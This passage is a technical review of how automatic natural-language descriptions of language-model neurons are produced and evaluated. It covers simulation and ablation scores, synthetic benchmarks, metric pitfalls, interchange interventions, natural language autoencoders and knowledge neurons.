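The first description is wrong about the neuron but still scores 0.85, because it correctly predicts the largest activation. The second scores 0.94. Doubling all the predictions would change neither score, since correlation does not depend on scale.

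Correlation also ignores how much each error matters to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore devised a second test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 XL runs. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(mean)

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of the altered model and those of the intact model, which is 0 if nothing changes. The numerator uses the simulated activations, and the denominator uses mean ablation. If mean ablation gives a divergence of 0.010 and the simulated activations give 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A description scores 0 if its simulated activations change the probabilities as much as mean ablation does. For a neuron that barely affects the output, both divergences are close to zero, so their ratio may be mostly noise.

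Because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case the explainer was writing descriptions that the simulator could use but people couldn't understand. But an independent audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found little to no causal efficacy even for the most confident explanations.

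### Why most of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI considered most of these neurons not very interesting. The vast majority scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and 0.151 to about 2%.

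A low score can result from the explainer, the simulator or the neuron. The explainer, GPT-4, was partly responsible. It wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores improved when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

Scores also depend on the simulator. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons whose published descriptions had scored above 0.35, then had GPT-4 describe the neurons again with the original prompt. With a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator, the new descriptions scored only 0.23 on average. The weaker simulator is one likely reason. Another is that the published descriptions had gone through extra rounds of refinement. A third is that choosing neurons for their high scores includes some that scored high partly by chance, and those scores tend to fall when measured again.

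There is also evidence that the neurons themselves are hard to describe. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these combinations had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The same models could evidently describe some things in that layer, so the neurons' low scores cannot be due only to weak explainers. But the search adjusted the weights to raise the score, so the score would probably have risen somewhat whatever the combinations represented.

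A description can look right to a careful reader and still predict the neuron's activations poorly. In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the authors rated descriptions of neurons from the group with published scores above 0.35, using a display of each neuron's activations and without knowing which prompt had produced each description. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the average rating was between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5 for every prompt, yet descriptions of neurons from that group had simulation scores of about 0.22.

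### Newer explainers and newer models

The most complete later set of descriptions comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research lab. They described all 458,752 hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Each unit's activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so they described the two directions separately. One neuron was most positive on text about the "eastern sierra" and the east coast, and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

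Their main improvement was to generate many descriptions and keep the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the candidate that scored 0.08 described mentions of stability and reliability. The explainer had apparently based that description on the meaning of "stable".

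Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small explainer on the winning descriptions and a small simulator on real activations. They then compared the automatic descriptions of 100 random neurons with those of a human expert:

| Simulator | Automatic | Human expert | Neurons on which automatic did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 |

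The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert made about three. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of attempts, quickly at first and then more slowly. The expert's lower scores may therefore come partly from making fewer attempts.

The table also shows why scores from different studies are hard to compare. Both rows use the same descriptions and neurons, but changing the simulator raises the automatic score from 0.38 to 0.61. The increase from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 therefore doesn't show that descriptions became four times as good. The subject model and the text also changed, and Choi and colleagues' score relies mostly on strongly activating excerpts. They also warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person,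 and so give higher scores to less clear descriptions.

More recent work has mostly tried to make descriptions less vague. In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues have one model propose broad hypotheses from the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. Other models split these hypotheses into simple parts and group the parts into separate meanings, and a final model revises each description using the neuron's activations. Liu and colleagues report higher correlations than with methods that write a single description in one pass, as expected for polysemantic neurons.

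### Descriptions with a known answer

A simulation score cannot show whether a better description exists. To find out, researchers need neurons whose correct descriptions they already know, so they create synthetic ones.

Bills and colleagues made 19 "neuron puzzles", each a set of texts with handmade activations that follow a rule. An explainer sees the texts and activations as it would for a real neuron, and its description can be compared with the rule. In one puzzle, shown on the project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the activations mark an unexpected word in a common idiom. GPT-4 described this puzzle three times with the original prompt, and the researchers judged all three descriptions correct.

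Lee and colleagues scored the puzzles automatically by turning each description and rule into a vector and measuring their cosine similarity. The average similarity was between 0.841 and 0.866 for all five prompts and both explainers, with GPT-4 slightly ahead of GPT-3.5. We can't tell from these averages how many puzzles an explainer solved, because the study gives no similarity for unrelated descriptions. With only 19 puzzles, the differences between prompts were also of borderline statistical significance. The puzzles are now a less useful test because some explainers have been shown the answers. For instance, Choi and colleagues included a solved puzzle in their prompt.

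Singh and colleagues tested their method, SASC, in a similar way, using artificial "neurons" that responded more strongly the closer a text was in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC recovered 88% of the phrases, and about 67% when there was a lot of noise or when the text it could search was restricted. They suspect these figures are too high, because the text SASC searched came from the same dataset as the phrases.

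Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a much larger benchmark with over 2,000 functions. Half of them operate on numbers and most of the others change strings of letters, but some imitate neurons that respond to a concept. To make one of these, they asked Vicuna-13B, an open language model, whether a word was associated with a concept such as road transport. If *p*₁ is the model's probability of answering "1" for yes and *p*₀ its probability of answering "0" for no, the artificial neuron's activation is

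*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

These neurons mostly behave as intended. Words that people had linked to a neuron's concept activated it at 0.85 on average, compared with 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. There are 140 such neurons, plus 60 that respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron would.

An explainer could work from ten given words, two of them related to the concept, test words of its own choosing, or do both. In one run, GPT-4 tried "cat", "tree" and "car", and only "car" produced a high activation (0.98). It then found that "bus" also produced a high activation, while "train" (0.13), "boat" and "airplane" produced low ones, and correctly concluded that the neuron responded to ground vehicles.

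To grade a description, a separate model saw it next to three inputs and had to pick the one that matched, so guessing would give a score of 0.33. The benchmark also includes functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital. These were the results:

| Explainer | Concepts, own inputs | Concepts, given examples | Concepts, both | Facts, own inputs | Facts, given examples | Facts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
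| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Without examples, the explainers often failed to find anything that activated the neuron. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't activate a neuron for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Starting from top-activating excerpts solves this problem for real neurons.

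The explainers also often found the general rule but missed the exceptions. Some of the fact functions return "undefined" for part of their domain, such as all countries in South America, and an explainer that doesn't test any of those countries will miss the exception. Functions made from two simpler ones were usually harder to describe as well. The best explainer failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. These results are from 2023, and today's models would probably do better.

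The grading may be too lenient. On the string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82 when the grader matched its descriptions to examples, but only 0.23 when the code it wrote had to reproduce the outputs exactly. Schwettmann and colleagues found that matching was more sensitive to small differences, such as "transportation" instead of "road transportation", than asking a model to compare two descriptions. But if the inputs are "bus", "skiing" and "Athena", the grader would choose "bus" for either description, so distinguishing them requires a close distractor such as "boat".

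### The same neuron in different datasets

Excerpts with high activations can also suggest a meaning that the neuron doesn't have. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied output coordinates of BERT-base's last layer, at a marker that BERT places before each sentence. They ran sentences from several datasets through the model and looked at the ones that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, three of the datasets suggested three different meanings:

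| Dataset | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object |

Anyone who had used only the Quora questions could have called it a song neuron with some confidence.

In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from neurons, but only 14% of the 29 random sets. The patterns often changed with the dataset, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. That average probably comes from few neurons, since there were only 25 sets.

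They also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the 33 sets from these directions. A consistent theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, because random directions produce one about as often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT's activations cluster. Sentences about similar things have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same few clusters and share a theme, even if the direction has nothing to do with that theme. Each dataset also fills a different region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could distinguish most of the datasets using only the activations. Changing the dataset therefore changes which cluster lies furthest along a given direction.

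A few unusual sentences produced many of the top activations. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top activations in that dataset. But leaving these sentences out did not remove the illusion. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

Some neurons do track certain words across different kinds of text, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find out which. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five equal bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. In a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily from band to band for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

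In simulation scoring, held-out text doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the same source as the excerpts the explainer saw. A "song neuron" description would predict neuron 221 well on new Quora questions but fail on novels. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Choi and colleagues drew on chat conversations and web pages, which makes a narrow description less likely to succeed, but they used the same two sources for writing and scoring descriptions.

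They noticed a related problem at lower activations. Some neurons that mattered to a behaviour were active well below their maximum, where the description might not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Metrics that miss errors in a description

A good metric should penalise descriptions that are too narrow as well as ones that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and tests whether common metrics penalise both.

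In that framework, a description is a set of labels marking which inputs it covers. Two tests corrupt these labels. The Missing Labels Test removes the label from some inputs that should have it, and the Extra Labels Test adds it to some that shouldn't. A metric fails if its score doesn't drop in response.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 20 tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 0 on the rest. A perfect description covers exactly those 20. A narrow one covers only ten of them, and a broad one covers all 20 and another 20 on which the neuron is off:

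| Metric | Perfect | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of covered tokens that activate the neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean activation difference: average on covered tokens minus average on others | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| AUC: chance that a covered token has a higher activation than another token (ties count half) | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Recall: share of activating tokens that are covered | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
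| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Missed activations don't affect precision, because it is calculated only on tokens that fit the description. The mean activation difference includes the other tokens, but only ten of them are missed activations and the neuron is off on the remaining 980, so the average barely changes. AUC has the same weakness, and both it and the mean difference become less sensitive to missed activations as the concept gets rarer.

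Recall does not penalise a description for being too broad, so one that covered every token in the text would get a perfect recall of 1. In this example, only IoU and correlation clearly penalise both overly broad and overly narrow descriptions.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that recall, AUC and the mean activation difference each fail at least one of their tests and should not be used alone. This also matters for neuron rankings, because Fan and colleagues' version of the Probeless score is the mean activation difference. If a researcher labelled only half of the past-tense verbs in a large text, a past-tense neuron's Probeless score would hardly change.

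Human evaluations often measure only recall. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most of them ask whether a description matches the inputs with the highest activations. This doesn't test whether the description also matches inputs that leave the neuron inactive.

Correlation works well for simulation scoring only if the text is representative. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, because most neurons are active so rarely that random text may contain hardly any activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng list this kind of sampling among the evaluations that fail. In the example, suppose a researcher scores the broad description on the 20 activating tokens and 20 random ones. There is about a two-in-three chance that the random tokens include none of the 20 that the description wrongly covers, and the correlation is then 1. For the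 narrow description, it would fall to about 0.58. This sampling therefore favours descriptions that are too broad.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Choi and colleagues added five random excerpts to the top 20 to penalise broad descriptions. But five excerpts of about 65 tokens each contain only about 325 tokens, so a word that occurs once in a thousand tokens would usually not appear in them.

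More random text would help, but testing a rare concept would take a lot of it. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead proposes searching for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In EleutherAI's example, "the buses stop here" could be one. The paper studies features from sparse autoencoders, but the same idea would work for neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which also studies sparse autoencoder features, offers five alternatives to simulation scoring that require less compute.

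### Scores for transformers with random weights

A high score on a representative sample, using a sound metric, shows that a description predicts a neuron's activations, but not that the model learned anything interesting. One way to check for the latter is to run the whole procedure on a transformer with random weights. If high scores reflect what a model has learned, the untrained model should score much lower.

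Heap and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 using sparse autoencoder features and found that trained and random transformers received similar scores. They did not test individual neurons, whose scores might compare differently. A random transformer might score well because its activations still depend on the current token, so a feature may respond to one word or word fragment much more than to others. A description such as "the token 'amy'" would then be accurate, and a high score would be correct.

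Trained models have neurons like this too. GPT-4 described neuron 541 in layer 5 of GPT-2 XL as responding to the word fragment "amy", and human raters gave two versions of this description 4.6 out of 5. Such a description may well be correct, but a neuron in a random network could receive a similar one.

A high average score is weak evidence that a method has found concepts the model learned, unless the method scores clearly lower on a model with random weights. Bills and colleagues used another comparison that addresses part of this problem, a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from its average on the current token, regardless of context. If a description predicts no better than the table, its score is no evidence that the neuron responds to anything beyond the current token.

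## Testing whether written explanations predict what the model does

A high simulation score shows that a description predicts a neuron's activations on a sample of text. The description may still fail on inputs chosen to expose its errors, and the model may not use the neuron for the concept described. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons for both problems.

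### Descriptions tested on chosen inputs

Huang and colleagues treated each description as a strict claim: the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the description and on no other string. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's own count was just over 1,000.) For each neuron, they built two sets of test sentences:

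- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. These show whether the neuron activates when it should.
- The researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fits the description. These show whether the neuron also activates when it shouldn't.

They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% to be valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

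In their terms, a Type I error is a string that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron, which lowers precision. A Type II error is a string that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description, which lowers recall. Suppose the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", and the neuron is active on "2000", "2002", "2003" and "pizza" but not on "2001". Then "2001" is a Type I error, "pizza" is a Type II error, and precision and recall are both 3/4.

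Average precision was 0.64, meaning that over a third of the strings that fit a description left the neuron inactive. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit its description. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain real information.

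Some errors suggest what the neuron responds to instead. One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on days that didn't follow the word "on", but active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed it. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to big or major ones. Among 100 descriptions with Type II errors, at least six involved antonyms like these. Most of the others involved unrelated but coherent concepts, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

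Within this sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, so the result doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless in general. Over such a narrow range, the correlation can be close to zero even if neurons scoring 0.9 have much better descriptions than those scoring 0.2.

The test also counts a barely positive activation the same as the neuron's maximum, so some Type II errors may come from activations too small to matter. Weak activations don't explain the errors for the neuron for minor changes, because its activations on major changes had a similar distribution to those on minor changes.

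### How a wrong description can get a perfect score

A description can be wrong about half the strings it covers and still have a simulation score of 1. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five contain "2000", so the description predicts their activations correctly. The error affects the score only if one of the random five contains "2001".

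If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contains "2001", one random excerpt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all five miss it with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. The probability that at least one contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

If 0.1% of excerpts would expose an error in a description, testing five random excerpts has a 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5% chance of catching it. A 50% chance would require 693 random excerpts, and a 95% chance would require nearly 3,000.

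Testing "2000" and "2001" equally often avoids this problem and gives a precision of 0.5, but it ignores how common each string is. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001" in natural text, the description would be right in 90% of the places where it predicts an activation. Precision on GPT-3.5's lists can therefore be higher or lower than precision on natural text.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two prompts

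To test whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its description, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. The model's answer is 2001.
2. Run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", for which the answer is normally 2024. Set the neuron to the recorded activation and let the model compute everything else as usual.
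3. Compare the new answer with the source's. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

If the model answers 2024, swapping this neuron was not enough. A third answer, such as 1999, would also count as a failure because the description predicts a specific change. This makes the test more demanding than an ablation that only measures whether the output gets worse.

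Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted. Each task had 256 pairs, made from at least 30 strings for which GPT-2 XL normally gives the right answer. The concepts covered 27% of all descriptions:

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert units; compare two numbers |
| Verbs | 9% | Form the past tense; tell whether a verb takes an object |
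| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose the right pronoun; name the office someone held |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Form the past tense; give the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Make a verb agree; make a pronoun agree |

The researchers mostly swapped groups of neurons, because they expected the model to spread each concept over many neurons. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to it, and swapped the top *K*%, with *K* ranging from 1 to 100. They compared this ranking with two baselines, one that chose neurons at random and one that chose neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens in the prompts.

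On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there they did far worse than the activation baseline. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation (1,280 of 6,400) accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when they covered several consecutive layers. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

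### How much weight the failures carry

Some of the activation baseline's lead over the descriptions is unsurprising, because the baseline selected neurons using the test prompts themselves. The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against the descriptions, but for some concepts it barely tests them. Only 0.1% of descriptions concern plurals, or about six neurons in an average layer, while the smallest selection is 64 neurons. Unless the plural neurons are concentrated in a few layers, most of the "plural" selection consists of neurons that GPT-4 never linked to plurals. A shortage of matching neurons can't explain the result for verbs, which account for about 576 neurons in an average layer.

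The selections also include many neurons with poor descriptions. The 1,700 neurons that score at least 0.8 average about 35 per layer, across all concepts combined. The intervention results are therefore better evidence about GPT-4's descriptions as a whole than about its best ones.

Two tasks per concept may be too few to reveal what a neuron does. For example, a neuron could track years to format dates correctly without helping to work out which year comes next. Huang and colleagues argue that one successful task is strong evidence for a description, while each failure only reduces confidence in it. By that standard, two failures should reduce confidence modestly, although the same result across several concepts is harder to dismiss.

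Expecting one neuron to change the answer may also be unreasonable. If several redundant neurons encode the year, swapping one can leave the answer at 2024 even though the model uses them all. The accuracy measure would record this as zero because it counts only complete changes of answer. Measuring how much more probable "2001" became would detect smaller contributions. Swapping a single neuron does not always fail, however. In the true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, swapping one neuron in a Llama model removed over half of the total effect on the verdict.

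GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the descriptions from 2023, and Huang and colleagues warn against extending the results to newer architectures. But their argument about five random excerpts doesn't depend on the model, so it applies to any score that uses so little random text.

A more basic objection is that GPT-4's descriptions cover only what activates each neuron, not the neuron's effects, because GPT-4 was given only the tokens that activated it. The intervention test refutes the further assumption that someone who wants to change how the model handles years should edit this neuron, but it can't refute the description "this neuron activates on years".

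### When the wording is too vague to test

A description also has to be clear enough to yield a prediction. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether "related food items" includes all Italian food, only pizza ingredients, or both. If the neuron activates on "mozzarella" but not on "lasagne", one reader could judge the description correct and another could judge it wrong.

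Phrases in GPT-4's descriptions such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" are ambiguous in another way. They could mean that the neuron responds to all such punctuation but most strongly to periods, or that it responds only to periods. Testing the neuron on a question mark could show which reading fits it, but not whether the description is correct, unless we know which reading was meant. Readers of a published list of 300,000 descriptions can't ask for clarification as they could in conversation.

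Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more precise language, such as a programming language. This would work well for a neuron that responds to words ending in "-ed", since a short program can check any string for that ending. It would help less with sarcasm or food related to pizza, because the program would need its own way to recognise them. Even in their year example, they had to specify that "between 2000 and 2003" includes both end years.

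### Descriptions based on a neuron's effects

If descriptions of inputs predict outputs poorly, one can write them from the outputs instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to do this.

The first, VocabProj, uses only the model's weights. It takes a hidden unit's outgoing vector *v*, treats it as if it were the model's final internal state and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

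scores = *W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*v*)

The matrix *W*ᵤ turns the model's last vector into token scores, and LayerNorm rescales that vector first. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The method captures only the neuron's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers, and it works worse in early layers.

The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts, then runs it again with the neuron held at a high activation. The description comes from the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. This method includes the neuron's effects through later layers, but in ordinary text a neuron would not stay at a high activation on every token.

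Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on top-activating excerpts, using two tests. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the neuron while the model wrote short texts, then did the same with two random neurons. A judge saw the description and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They adjusted the amplification so that next-token probabilities shifted by similar amounts for each neuron, to avoid favouring neurons with stronger effects.

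On 2,560 hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of the excerpt-based descriptions passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange, which are output-based. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which had been selected from many candidates, reached 89.8%. The output-based descriptions did better on the output test, but scores were still low, reaching only 45 to 50% in feed-forward layers.

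The input test is easy to pass, since any difference in the right direction is enough. The description "verbs" would probably pass even if the neuron responds only to past-tense verbs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may oversimplify and that the output test is fairly noisy. Their results still support their main point that a description of what activates a neuron can be a poor guide to what the neuron promotes. They also cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which found that several activation-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on interventions.

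One of their examples activated mainly on text about business and financial competition but promoted words about war. Together, the two suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best, though Choi and colleagues' descriptions still did better on the input test. Output-based descriptions also take much less compute, because they don't require a search through a large corpus. But they depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may miss a neuron that tracks something hard to express in tokens, such as a word's position in the text.

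### Recovering an activation from a text

A newer method tests an explanation by trying to recover the activations from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a model's whole activation vector at one token instead of individual neurons. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns the vector *h* into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, and the score is

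1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect recovery would score 1. The researchers' own models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But the paper cautions that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

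Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully recovering an activation from a text shows only that the text identifies the activation. They imagine an explanation that first links the activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then attributes it to a decision by the model to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If someone replaced the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, and the truth of the claim would not directly affect it.

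The same argument applies to simulation scores. Suppose a description of neuron 412 reads "words ending in '-ed'; makes the model continue in the past tense". A simulator can predict the neuron's activations from the first half alone, so a good score is not evidence for the second half.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a similar argument on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test measured whether the reconstructor produced a closer match to an activation from that activation's own explanation than from another text. The activation's own explanation gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When the other text was the same explanation with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%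 that includes the 50% expected by chance.

But Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, which is doubtful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check explanations against the source text. The model classified 92.6% of claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder they examined as unsupported or contradicted. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance. The near-tie still shows that the reconstructor is insensitive to single claims, but it is weaker evidence about how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

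Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoided this assumption by changing one claim at a time and measuring only whether the reconstruction of the activations got worse. It got detectably worse for about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, even though the full explanations reconstructed the activations well. The test has low sensitivity, so the 2% is a lower bound.

An explanation can be useful even when many of its details are false. Lek and colleagues gave a separate model only the explanation and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. The model chose correctly at least 96% of the time for each of four released autoencoders, even though over 75% of each autoencoder's claims were unsupported or contradicted. One would expect this if the explanations identify activations well without describing them accurately.

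Interventions can test the rest of an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an explanation suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, it changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

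Šekrst and Geld propose using the same procedure to check individual claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, readers should treat the claim as unverified, because the score doesn't support it. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalised", the model's choices changed too, but Šekrst and Geld note that the activation could still represent a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

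## Claims about knowledge, hallucination and language neurons re-examined

Researchers have claimed to find neurons that store facts, neurons that produce false answers and neurons that handle a single language. Each claim has several parts, some of which later studies have tested separately. The neurons' activations may show whether the behaviour is present (detection). Changing the neurons may alter the behaviour (causal effect) without affecting other behaviour (specificity). These neurons may also be the only ones responsible for the behaviour (unique location).

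### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express individual facts in BERT-base. They used 27,738 facts and about nine differently worded prompts for each, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they examined the hidden units at the blank:

1. Score every hidden unit on each prompt with integrated gradients, using zero as the baseline and the probability of the correct answer as the output.
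2. Keep the units that score more than 20% of the highest score on that prompt.
3. Keep only those that recur across the fact's prompts, to remove units that respond to a particular wording. The cut-off starts at 70% of prompts and moves until the average fact has two to five neurons.

This gave an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen by activation alone, setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

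The effect of zeroing is partly expected from how the neurons are selected. With zero as the baseline, a neuron's integrated-gradients score equals *f*(*a*) − *f*(0), which is how far the probability of the correct answer falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore selects the neurons whose individual removal lowers this probability most, and the test then removes them. The test still shows how large the effect is for a whole group, and doubling their activations goes beyond the range that the score covers.

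The evidence for specificity is fairly good. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 for neurons chosen by activation. But two facts of the same kind shared 1.23 of their four or so neurons, so some of these may track a relation such as "capital of" rather than one particular fact.

Detection is harder to judge. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mention only Ireland. But in the second group the hidden word was random, so the neurons might simply be active whenever BERT is about to predict the name of a city.

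Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' outgoing vectors. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never when they edited random neurons. But a random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt, in which case editing its outgoing vector would have little effect. Editing other neurons that are active on the same prompt would be a stricter control.

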